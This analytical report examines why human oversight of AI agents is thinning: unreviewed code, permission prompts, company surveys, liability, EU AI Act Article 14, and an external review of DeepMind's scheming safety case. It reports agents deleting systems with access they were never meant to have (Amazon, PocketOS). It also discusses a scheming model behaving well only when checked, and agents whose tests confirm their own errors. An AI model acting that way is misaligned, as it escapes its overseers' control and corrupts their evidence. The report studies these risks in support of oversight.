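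The proposal keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that requires a named person to be accountable for it. Many defenders of human review would also accept less of it for routine changes, so much of the disagreement is about which changes need it. As with Amazon's reported senior sign-off, a rule based on what a change could break seems better than one based on who wrote it.

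The claim that human review gives little assurance has some support, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most of their agent's defects unfixed. Monperrus's evidence that agents can take over review is weaker. One of the main pieces is SWE-bench, a set of real software problems of which the best agents solve more than 80%. It tests whether an agent can write code that passes the tests, not whether it can find faults in code that already passes them. Settling the question would require an experiment that compares the faults reaching users with and without human review, and Monperrus doesn't cite one.

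### What people may lose

Critics worry that developers will no longer understand their own software. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads to map practitioners' arguments about review. One argument describes a vicious circle in which reviewers who skim the code don't learn how it works, so they are less able to judge the next change. Agarwal and colleagues present this as an untested theory. Monperrus replies that agents can explain code on request, but suggests pair programming and mentoring to preserve the informal exchange between colleagues. These explanations are probably enough for routine maintenance, but they help less when the software fails in a way the agent can't diagnose and nobody on the team knows where to start.

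Responsibility is also unclear. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that current regulation isn't ready for it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that reviewers wanted credible tests and a clearly accountable person behind AI-written changes. A company can name an accountable person without requiring them to read every line, but it should be clear about what their approval means. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only people's approvals towards the approval requirement.

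The most serious technical objection is that tests and model reviewers can repeat the author's mistake. Suppose a shop wants a $10 discount applied before 20% tax, but its request doesn't specify the order. An item priced at $100 should cost $108, but the agent applies the discount after tax and charges $110. It also writes a test that checks for $110, so the test passes. A reviewer built on the same model may read the request in the same way and approve the code. Keeping the test outside the codebase, as StrongDM does, wouldn't help if a model wrote that test from the same request.

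Of the changes agents make, people seem to review tests the least. Agarwal and colleagues found that in projects that merged some pull requests without human review, 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Skipping review of tests is a sensible way to save time while people still read the main code, but it is risky if the tests are meant to replace that reading.

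Monperrus suggests using several different models as reviewers. This works well if they miss different faults. If three reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, only 0.8% get past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses are faults that none of the three can detect, about 10% get through, and adding more reviewers of the same kind barely helps.

A person can bring information that the models don't have, though not necessarily by reading the diff. Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One of them ran the tests five times on an agent-built change that had passed the automatic checks. A test failed in three runs, and the author fixed the problem before the merge.

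## How far companies have gone, and what holds them back

The teams at OpenAI and StrongDM that merge code without reading it are small groups of specialists. Most businesses are more cautious. In an August 2026 survey by the technology site VentureBeat, about a third of businesses with autonomous agents let some of those agents change live systems without human approval. More of these businesses expected to keep human approval than in July.

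### VentureBeat's three surveys

VentureBeat surveyed businesses in June, July and August, asking whether they let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the July and August results. The June figures come from Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* and Machine Learning Times. July's failure rate comes from a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*.

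| | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow unreviewed changes or are building towards them | 66% | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | – | 20% | 42% |
| Had an agent pass its tests and then fail a customer | 50% | just under 50% | 61% |

In the first two rows, the July and August figures exclude businesses without autonomous agents, while June's 66% seems to include them. The August figure is 47% when those businesses are included.

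The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at businesses with autonomous agents. Of those businesses, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for specific low-risk agents or tasks, and another 24% were building towards doing so. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. VentureBeat calls the rise from 20% to 42% statistically significant.

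The August sample also had more people with the final say on buying AI, at 53% compared with 44% in July. This can't explain the fall, because in both months these buyers were more willing than other respondents to drop human approval. Having more of them should have raised the August figure by about two points. Among these buyers, the share willing to drop human approval fell from 88% to 61%.

Self-selection is a bigger problem, because each survey reached a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. Between the two surveys, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies rarely change tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in ways that their job titles don't capture. These differences may also explain some of the fall in willingness to drop approval. The 75% and 56% also include plans, which are much easier to abandon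 than working systems.

The 61% in the last row covers businesses that test agents before deployment, and it depends on how many agents or features each one released. If 5% of releases pass the tests and then fail a customer, a company with 18 releases in a year has a 60% chance of at least one such failure. So the figure doesn't measure how good the tests are. It also doesn't show that a human reviewer would have caught the faults, but it does show that passing a test is weak grounds for removing the reviewer.

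According to the July summary, companies that had suffered such a failure were the most likely to remove people from the process. Heavy users of agents have more chances to fail and more to gain from skipping human approval, which could produce this pattern even if failures make companies more careful.

Few companies seem to have budgeted for their change of mind. In August, 30% of respondents said human review would be the reliability investment that grew most over the next year, compared with 31% in July. Of the August respondents, 26% chose tools for monitoring live software and 21% chose automated testing. A company that keeps human approval while its agents produce more work will need more reviewers, or it will have the same growing queue as in code review.

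### Larger samples

*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar figures for a looser question, from a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The figure was highest for chatbots and virtual agents. A chatbot that tells customers the opening hours would count, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can do serious damage.

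EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 senior business and government leaders what their agents do or are allowed to do. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* gives the results, which were published in December.

| Use or permission | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Lower-risk internal work | 83% |
| Tasks that involve customers | 60% |
| Making or approving material business decisions | 41% |
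| Starting financial transactions | 21% |
| Signing and executing contracts | 19% |

Organisations let agents do less as the stakes rise. These figures don't show how many organisations have dropped human approval, because an agent that starts a payment may still need a person to release it.

Companies look much more cautious in some surveys. APMdigest describes one in which people still verified 69% of agents' decisions and only 13% of organisations used fully autonomous agents. Fortune (December 2025) reported a Harvard Business Review survey in which 43% of respondents trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks. These results are compatible with the higher figures above, since a company can let one agent act alone and still check most of what its agents do.

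But the number of unchecked decisions can rise even if the share that people check stays the same. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. If people check 69 of every 100 decisions and agents start making twice as many, the number of unchecked decisions rises from 31 to 62. To keep it at 31, people would have to check 169 of the 200.

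### The case for removing people

Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at MIT Sloan, argues in the 2026 book *No One Works Here* that human approval has become a competitive weakness. In MIT Sloan's excerpt, *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, Cheek writes that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a person for decisions "a machine could have made yesterday". Cheek limits the claim to decisions that might not need a person.

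A lender that answers in five minutes will win customers from one that takes two days, even if the slower lender judges slightly better. In an IBM survey that EconoTimes mentions, 75% of respondents said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, describes an EY survey of 202 decision-makers at large US public companies. Of the companies testing or deploying agents, 47% admitted bypassing governance at some point to meet a deadline.

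EY (2026) also found that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting. This is less informative than the previous finding, because hardly any business vets anything exhaustively.

People who want faster review of AI projects can still want review. In the survey that Pogorelec describes, 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Pogorelec concludes that the people who want a shorter sign-off don't trust the sign-off. This makes sense if the present process is both slow and poor, for example if a committee meets only once a month and doesn't understand the agents it approves.

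IBM, which sells agent software, holds that in high-stakes work agents should recommend and people should decide. It agrees with Cheek about most cases. Both would presumably let a machine sort incoming mail, and Cheek doesn't argue that a machine should make every decision. They differ over the burden of proof, which falls on whoever wants to keep a person under Cheek's argument and on whoever wants to remove one under IBM's.

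Whether a company drops human review should depend on how much harm an error would do and how soon the company would find out. Somebody will notice a misfiled letter and move it, but an agent could approve bad loans for a year before the company discovers the problem.

### Insurance claims and loans

Insurers already divide claims between machines and people. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, chief executive of Taktile, which sells decision software to banks and insurers, describes the process in *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026). An agent reads the claim documents and compares them with the customer's coverage, and then the insurer's fixed rules apply. Routine claims go through automatically, and unusual ones go to a person. Companies often start with a narrow group of simple cases and expand it as the agent proves accurate.

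Managers tend to watch the share of cases handled without a person because it is easy to measure. Wehmeyer warns that this share can rise while the business gets worse. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month and raises the automated share from 60% to 80%. If an employee would have spent 20 minutes on each of the extra 2,000 claims, at $45 an hour, the insurer saves $30,000 a month. But if the average claim is $2,000 and the agent wrongly pays one more in a hundred than the employee would have, those 20 extra payments cost $40,000, leaving the insurer $10,000 a month worse off.

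These figures are invented, but they show how small a drop in accuracy the insurer can tolerate. Wehmeyer recommends tracking approval rates and how often people correct the agent, and testing the agent on old cases with known outcomes. But if employees see only unusual claims, their corrections won't reveal routine claims that the agent wrongly paid, so the insurer would also need to send them some routine claims at random.

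A bank's past lending decisions are also an incomplete test of an agent, because the bank eventually learns which approved loans went bad but rarely learns whether the customers it rejected would have repaid. An agent that refuses too many people can therefore look accurate, since every loan it does approve is safe.

Wehmeyer also wants reviewers to see what information the agent used and how it reached its conclusion, so that review "doesn't become a rubber stamp". Wehmeyer's company sells software that shows this, but the advice fits the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, in which people refused more of the harmful requests when the prompt contained more information.

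### Choosing how much to review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to work out how much human review an agent needs. The company first sets a reliability target and runs the agent on cases with known answers. It then compares rules for sending cases to a person, such as escalating every case where the agent reports low confidence. It picks the cheapest rule that meets the target, counting the cost of both the agent and the reviewers. It then tests that rule on new cases, because a rule can meet the target on the first set by luck.

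One test used 750 audits of patient records, in which an agent had to determine, for example, whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach a target of 76%, however, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

For 1,000 audits, that is 392 reviews compared with 296. If each review takes a clinician 15 minutes, the model that looks slightly better requires 24 more hours of work, probably because Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to single out. An agent's low-confidence answers go to the reviewer, so a mistake it makes with high confidence is left among the correct answers.

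How much review a company can drop depends on its accuracy target as well as the agent's accuracy, which undermines the simplest argument for removing people, that the agent has become accurate enough. At 76%, nearly one audit in four is still wrong, and a hospital that wanted 95% would have to send its clinicians many more cases. The 76% target also treats every error as equally bad, though Chatrath and colleagues let a company add a limit on rare, severe losses, such as a deleted database or a fatal medical error.

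### Who pays for a mistake

A company can't normally avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

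This sum is too small to justify having an employee approve every answer. If each approval cost C$1, the airline would save money only if the approvals prevented more than one such loss per 812 conversations. But software tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes them easier to find. If the wrong answer occurs in 2% of conversations, an employee who reads 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of seeing it at least once. For small, repeated harms, reading a sample can replace approving every action. It doesn't work for a rare, large loss such as the one at PocketOS, which has to be prevented the first time.

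The legal standard also affects what kind of review a company keeps. Under strict liability, which Catalini and colleagues favour, the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so review helps only if it prevents harm. Under a negligence standard, the company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. A record of human approvals may then be useful in court even if the reviewers barely read what they approved, so a company could end up paying for approvals mainly to have that record.

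Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to keep human review. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If an insurer adopts the broadest of these, it doesn't pay for harm arising from generative AI, whether or not a person approved the action. The insured company then has more reason to review the AI's actions because it has more to lose from a mistake, but doing so doesn't get it better insurance terms.

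An insurer could make human approval a condition of coverage. Suppose a policy covers a mistaken payment above $10,000 only if a person approved it. A company that drops the approval would save a few minutes on each of these payments but bear the full loss from any mistakes. The condition would do little for safety if the insurer required only a record of approval, because a person could approve payments without checking them.

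Audits make removing human review more expensive because a company has to be able to explain its agents' decisions later. In a survey of nearly 1,000 senior US business leaders, reported in Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm*, 78% lacked full confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. That result looks worse than it is, because the 78% includes anyone who was only 90% confident. Still, many companies probably lack the necessary records, as Bashi AI did for some of its code approvals.

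A formal review before deployment may be better value than approving actions one by one. In the EY survey that Neely describes, 92% of organisations that put AI through such a review found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. The changed decisions are more impressive, because almost any thorough review finds something. Reviewers can also look at the agent's permissions as a whole, and it was the permissions that allowed the deletions at Amazon and PocketOS.

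Organisations with better controls over their agents appear more willing to drop human approval. EY and Oxford Economics found that only 6% of organisations, or about 105, could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Of these, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Better controls may have made leaders more confident, or organisations that were keen on autonomous agents may have invested more in controls.

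### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
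- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Large companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

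Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. In other uses, such as lending, a bank could let an agent approve loans automatically if a trained employee could follow its work, reverse its decisions and stop it. In the EY and Oxford Economics survey, 65% of organisations said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, so about a third would have trouble meeting the requirement to be able to stop it.

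The high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't name insurance claims in general, and an agent that repairs a shop's billing page would normally fall outside it. Article 14 is therefore a possible model for overseeing most of the coding agents discussed so far, but it doesn't legally require companies to keep that oversight.

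It also does not apply yet. These duties were due to start for the listed systems in August 2026, but the law firm COBALT says an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed several deadlines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will now apply to the listed systems from December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, Data Protection Report (2026) gives August 2, 2028, and says the delay allows time to publish technical standards on how to comply.

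The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the amendments only delayed the requirements for high-risk systems and left excessive demands in place. Because of the delay, a bank choosing an agent now can save money by removing its reviewers, but it may have to rebuild the oversight within a year, after the experienced reviewers have moved to other jobs. EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions about individuals that have legal or similarly serious effects.

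### Should rules require approval of every action?

Anthropic argued in its February study of agent use that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. This position suits Anthropic's commercial interests, but the evidence on how people answer permission prompts supports it well, and Article 14 takes much the same approach for most systems.

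Approving every action becomes even harder as companies deploy more agents. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that large companies will deploy thousands of them. Under the earlier assumptions of 60 prompts per agent per day and 20 seconds to read each one, 1,000 agents would require 333 hours of reading a day. That would occupy 42 people for full eight-hour days, and few of them would stay attentive.

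The best argument for a strict rule is that it is easy to enforce. A regulator can check whether a payment has an approval attached, but "effective oversight" is a matter of judgement, and the company making that judgement saves money if it decides that less is enough. A strict rule also makes sense where the actions are few and the harm is severe. Two people can carefully confirm five biometric matches a day, but the same rule would be useless for a coding agent's file edits.

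A regulator could avoid some of this trade-off by letting companies choose between human reviewers, models and fixed limits, but requiring them to test their checks by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions. Companies would have to report how often their checks missed the imitations and how often they blocked safe actions.

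## Whether good behaviour by models is what thins oversight

One explanation for thinner oversight is that people stop checking models because they behave well. The cases described so far only partly support this. People dropped checks for several reasons, and in two cases nobody seems to have decided to drop them.

### Who dropped the check

| Case | Who dropped the human check | What took its place | Did a human check come back? |
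|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass modes and broad allow rules in Claude Code | Users | Nothing, apart from more interruptions by experienced users | No, though auto mode sends commands under broad rules to a model |
| Claude Code's default setting | The vendor | An automatic approver | Only after repeated blocks, or by choice |
| Code at StrongDM and in OpenAI's agent-built product | Team leaders | Tests and model reviewers | Not so far as either team reports |
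| Agents' code on public GitHub projects | Project maintainers | Often nothing | Yes, the unreviewed share fell from over half to about 12% |
| Amazon's Cost Explorer | Apparently nobody, since the agent inherited an engineer's access | Nothing | Yes, peer review for production access |
| PocketOS's database | Apparently nobody, since the agent found a powerful token | Nothing | No, but Railway made such deletions reversible |

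Good behaviour could plausibly explain the first four rows, but it is a poor explanation for the last two. None of the reports on Amazon quotes an engineer who trusted Kiro because of its record.

The human checks that came back covered finished code or access to live systems. The businesses that became more supportive of human approval between July and August were also talking about changes to live systems. Nobody in these cases went back to approving every command, the check that costs the most per problem found.

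### The claim, step by step

The full claim has five steps:

1. Models behave well in most of what they do.
2. Checks therefore rarely find anything.
3. The cost of checking stays visible every day.
4. Users, vendors and employers each drop some of the checking.
5. Nobody decides how much checking should be left in total.

The first two steps fit the evidence. In the snapshot of Codex actions that Trębacz and colleagues published, the automatic approver denied only 7 of 720 requests. But a check can also find little because it misses errors. Suppose a developer rightly stops one command in 1,000. If the developer catches every bad command, the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, but if the developer catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the agent gets more than seven in 1,000 wrong. The developer sees the same number of errors in both cases, so a mediocre agent with an inattentive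 reviewer can earn a good reputation.

Long before coding agents existed, researchers studied whether a machine's good reputation reduces the attention people pay to it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency to rely too much on machines, cites an experiment that varied the reliability of an automated system. People detected more of the system's failures when it was less reliable. This is better causal evidence than a survey because the experimenters controlled the reliability. But even with an unreliable system, people detected fewer errors than when they did the task by hand, so handing the task over reduces attention to some extent by itself.

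*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews research in which people got worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watched for them. It also reports that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Coding agents fail far more often, so the size of the effect may differ.

Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who gave different reasons for checking its work more or less carefully. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another checked less when rushing, and a third checked high-value work more carefully. A fourth had started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. So a good track record, haste and low stakes can all reduce checking, sometimes in the same person.

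### Annoyance and real improvement

The main rival explanation at the third step is that people find permission prompts annoying. Claude Code has a flag that skips them, and using it was easier than setting up a sandbox, which Anthropic points out needs more configuring for each new capability. The flag appealed to people whether or not a new model had improved.

Annoyance probably makes people want to turn off an agent's prompts, and decent behaviour by the agent lets them keep the prompts off without bad consequences. A developer whose agent deleted the wrong files every week would probably find the prompts just as tiresome, but would read them or stop using the agent.

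People may also check less because agents have become more reliable, in which case less oversight could be sensible. But Anthropic concluded in its autonomy study that better models are probably not the only reason agents run longer without a person. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the company's explanation, a "deployment overhang", meaning models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, people could go on dropping checks for months without any new improvement in the models.

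Part of the evidence for an overhang is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This estimate measures capability, and an agent that completes a five-hour task may still have done something along the way that its user would not have allowed.

Reliability does not seem to be the main factor in how much freedom developers give agents. If it were, developers would presumably give agents more freedom in the work agents do best, and would roughly agree with one another. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. Even in testing, where more than half of developers gave agents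 a lot of freedom, 12% supervised them closely.

This counts against the idea that developers carefully match oversight to an agent's performance. It is weaker evidence about change over time, because better models could have raised everyone's rating by a point without changing the differences between people. Also, when Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned reliability.

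### Competition, pressure and the total

The fourth step has other possible explanations that hardly depend on models behaving well. OpenAI released Auto-review about a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode. Fear of losing customers to a less irritating product would explain that speed, but the two companies could also have been responding to the same complaint from their users. Competition can also favour stricter checks. In August, Anthropic published the results of attacks on its own models alongside results for OpenAI's models, which gives both companies a reason to improve their approvers.

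Pressure for output is better documented. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Stronger agreement was weakly correlated (about 0.2) with feeling more pressure to keep up with others. One respondent complained that AI created more work than it solved because it wrote so many lines for each change, but said "we are very pressured to use it". Good behaviour can't explain thinner oversight in that case, because the developer doesn't think the agent behaves well.

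The volume of output alone can also thin oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for when agents produce more than people can review, which can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

The fifth step, that nobody decides on the total, matters because losses multiply when several parties each drop a check. Suppose a company relies on permission prompts, code review and narrow access rights, and each independently stops half of the harmful actions that reach it. Of 100 harmful attempts, 12.5 get through on average. That number doubles to 25 if users turn off the prompts, doubles again to 50 if a manager then makes code review optional, and reaches 100, eight times the original, if an administrator also gives the agent broad access to save time.

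The Amazon case fits this step well, because an engineer's access was too broad and the usual second approval didn't apply. StrongDM doesn't fit, because the leaders of its AI team openly decided that nobody would read the code and designed the replacement for human review as a whole. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on agents' permissions together, since individual habits otherwise have so much influence.

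### Telling the causes apart

The causes lead to different predictions:

| If the main cause is | Then we should see |
|---|---|
| A clean record | People miss more planted errors after a run of good work, even with few prompts and no deadline |
| Annoyance with prompts | People catch more planted errors when there are fewer prompts, however reliable the agent is |
| Pressure for output | Checking recovers when an employer drops its targets |
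| Competition between vendors | Vendors loosen their defaults soon after a rival does, whatever their own safety results |
| Real gains in reliability | Harm to live systems falls even as checks disappear |

Companies can't tell from the figures they already have whether good behaviour by models is what thins oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. But if a team's rejection rate falls from 4% to 2%, the agent may be making half as many mistakes, or the reviewers may be half as attentive. An employer can find out which by planting errors, because it controls how many there are and how hard they are to spot. If reviewers still catch 60% of the planted errors, as they did before, the agent has probably improved, but if they now catch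 30%, their reduced attention explains the whole drop in rejections.

An experimenter could separate the effect of a clean record from that of annoyance by randomly assigning developers to four groups. Each group would get a different combination of mistake rate and prompt rate. Its agent would make a visible mistake once in 20 tasks or once in 200, and would send 10 prompts a day or 60. All four groups would get the same planted commands over several weeks. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with coding agents, although it needs no new technology.

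Weak review could also make a model's behaviour look better than it is. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in the same paper that developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success, and may train on it. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim. If training rewards those summaries, later agents will produce more of them, reviewers will object less, and the models' record will look even better. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and doesn't show that it has happened.

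### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has taken 1,000 actions and none did harm. If each action independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 1,000, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. In general, the bound after n harmless actions is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

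A record of 1,000 clean actions is compatible with up to 300 failures in the next 100,000. This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean actions. At 60 a day, one developer would need 20 years to collect them. A vendor could collect them from 5,000 developers in a day, but it would have to know how every action turned out.

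That last condition is hard to meet because most developers know only that they noticed nothing wrong. If a developer would notice just 13.6% of failures, 1,000 apparently clean actions provide about as much evidence as 136 fully checked ones. The bound on the failure rate then rises to 2.2%, or up to 2,200 failures in the next 100,000 actions.

The actions are rarely independent either. An agent that takes ten similar steps in each of 100 tasks may have given the developer closer to 100 independent trials than 1,000, which would put the bound at 3%. The trials also cover only situations the agent has already met. It may edit billing pages without trouble for months before it first finds login details for a customer database. In principle, a new model also starts a new record, but people are likely to carry over their trust from the old one.

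Another problem is that the formula counts every failure equally, however severe. Suppose the worst command would destroy a database worth $100,000, and a developer paid $45 an hour spends 20 seconds reading each prompt and loses two minutes to the interruption. Each check costs $1.75. Even if the developer catches only 13.6% of such commands, checking saves money on average when more than about one command in 7,800 is that dangerous. Ruling that out would take some 23,000 clean actions, so a thousand are not enough to justify ending the checks.

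For the rarest and worst failures, no practical record is long enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. They say that no known method can show this just by testing a system's behaviour from outside. By the rule above, a record would need three billion clean trials to show it.

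A model's clean record would be almost worthless as evidence if the model deliberately hid its aims. It could behave perfectly whenever it expected a check, and its record would look the same as a harmless model's, however long it grew. Dropping the check would also change the conditions under which the model had earned that record. Such a model could disguise its requests or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check, as Trębacz and colleagues note. Hidden aims aren't needed to explain either the Amazon deletion or the PocketOS one. The possibility matters mainly to people who want to infer from ordinary good behaviour that a much more capable agent needs no supervision.

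### Multiplying two safeguards

When a person reviews an agent's actions, the rate of harm depends on both:

harm rate = agent's error rate × reviewer's miss rate

If a reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful actions and misses 86.4%, removing that reviewer multiplies harm by 1/0.864, an increase of about 16%. Removing a reviewer who catches 80% multiplies harm by five. To make up for the loss, the agent's error rate would have to fall by about 14% in the first case and by 80% in the second. Much of the disagreement about human approval arises because people assume different catch rates.

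Replacing human reviewers with an automatic approver is different from removing review. Auto mode missed 11% of the blatant commands in Anthropic's experiment. A company that replaced reviewers like the testers with auto mode would cut the harm from such commands by about 87%. This estimate doesn't apply to vague requests on shared systems, where automatic approvers do much worse and nobody has measured how well people do on the same cases.

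Keeping both the human and the AI check looks better still. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) concludes that even a fairly inaccurate AI can be worth having as a second check, because the joint system fails only when the person and the AI miss the same hazard. If a person catches 80% of hazards and a weak AI independently catches 60%, both miss 8% (0.2 × 0.4), compared with 20% for the person alone.

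This multiplication assumes that the two miss things independently. In Anthropic's experiment, 110 commands got past both the testers and auto mode, compared with about 100 if that assumption had held. The formula is therefore only slightly too optimistic for obvious commands. But the testers didn't know that a model would judge the same commands, so the experiment couldn't show whether a second safeguard makes people careless.

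*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* acknowledges that complacency could reduce the gain. If the person relaxes and catches only 50% of hazards, the joint miss rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which is no better than the person would do without the AI.

The same thing can happen when the agent itself improves. In these invented figures, an agent takes 10,000 actions:

| Harmful attempts | Reviewer catches | Harmful actions that get through |
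|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 50 | 60% | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 10 | 40% | 6 |
| 10 | None | 10 |

A company that measured once how much its reviewers catch, and then bought a better agent, would expect the result in the second row. If the agent's good reputation makes reviewers less careful, the company may get the result in the third or fourth row instead, and be no safer or even worse off. Its managers would be unlikely to notice, because reviewers who catch less also report fewer problems.

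This effect has a limit. If a reviewer already misses 20% of harmful actions, the miss rate can rise at most fivefold, to 100%. An agent that becomes ten times as reliable therefore does less harm per action even if nobody reads anything. Reviewers as weak as the testers have hardly any attention left to lose. People who favour dropping approval can fairly point this out, but it holds only *per action*. If the better agent is so convenient that the company gives it ten times as much work, the total rises from 20 harmful actions at the start to 100 in the last row.

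### Do companies oversee AI as closely as employees?

The *safety case* that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 relied on an assumption about human oversight. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm inside the company by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

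Part of the case was roughly that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and that AI systems will work under comparable oversight. On this argument, a scheming model would need the stealth of a top human, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked it.

Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case from outside. They found that this analogy needs three premises, none of which DeepMind had established: that ordinary oversight has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders, that companies will oversee AI at least as closely as they oversee people, and that AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight.

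They cite two accidents against the first premise. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after releasing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. As with the deletion at Amazon, one bad change passed through ordinary controls in each case, and nobody had to hide anything.

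DeepMind itself had listed several doubts about the other two premises, including that economic incentives might lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly than people. Barrett and colleagues add that trust tends to grow and that people may relax permission checks to work faster. They also describe how an organisation could gradually relax oversight even if the model is well-meaning. Teams start by giving the model low-risk work such as documentation. The model does it well, so they give it more autonomy and check its work less closely, until it writes most of the software and nobody understands the result well enough to notice a problem. Barrett and colleagues call this "highly plausible" unless a company works to prevent it.

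AI may also write the code for the monitors that later supervise AI. A fault in that code, deliberate or not, weakens the oversight the argument depends on.

The review shows that the assumption lacks support, but it doesn't show that the assumption is false. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and no data on how its staff supervise Gemini. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research.

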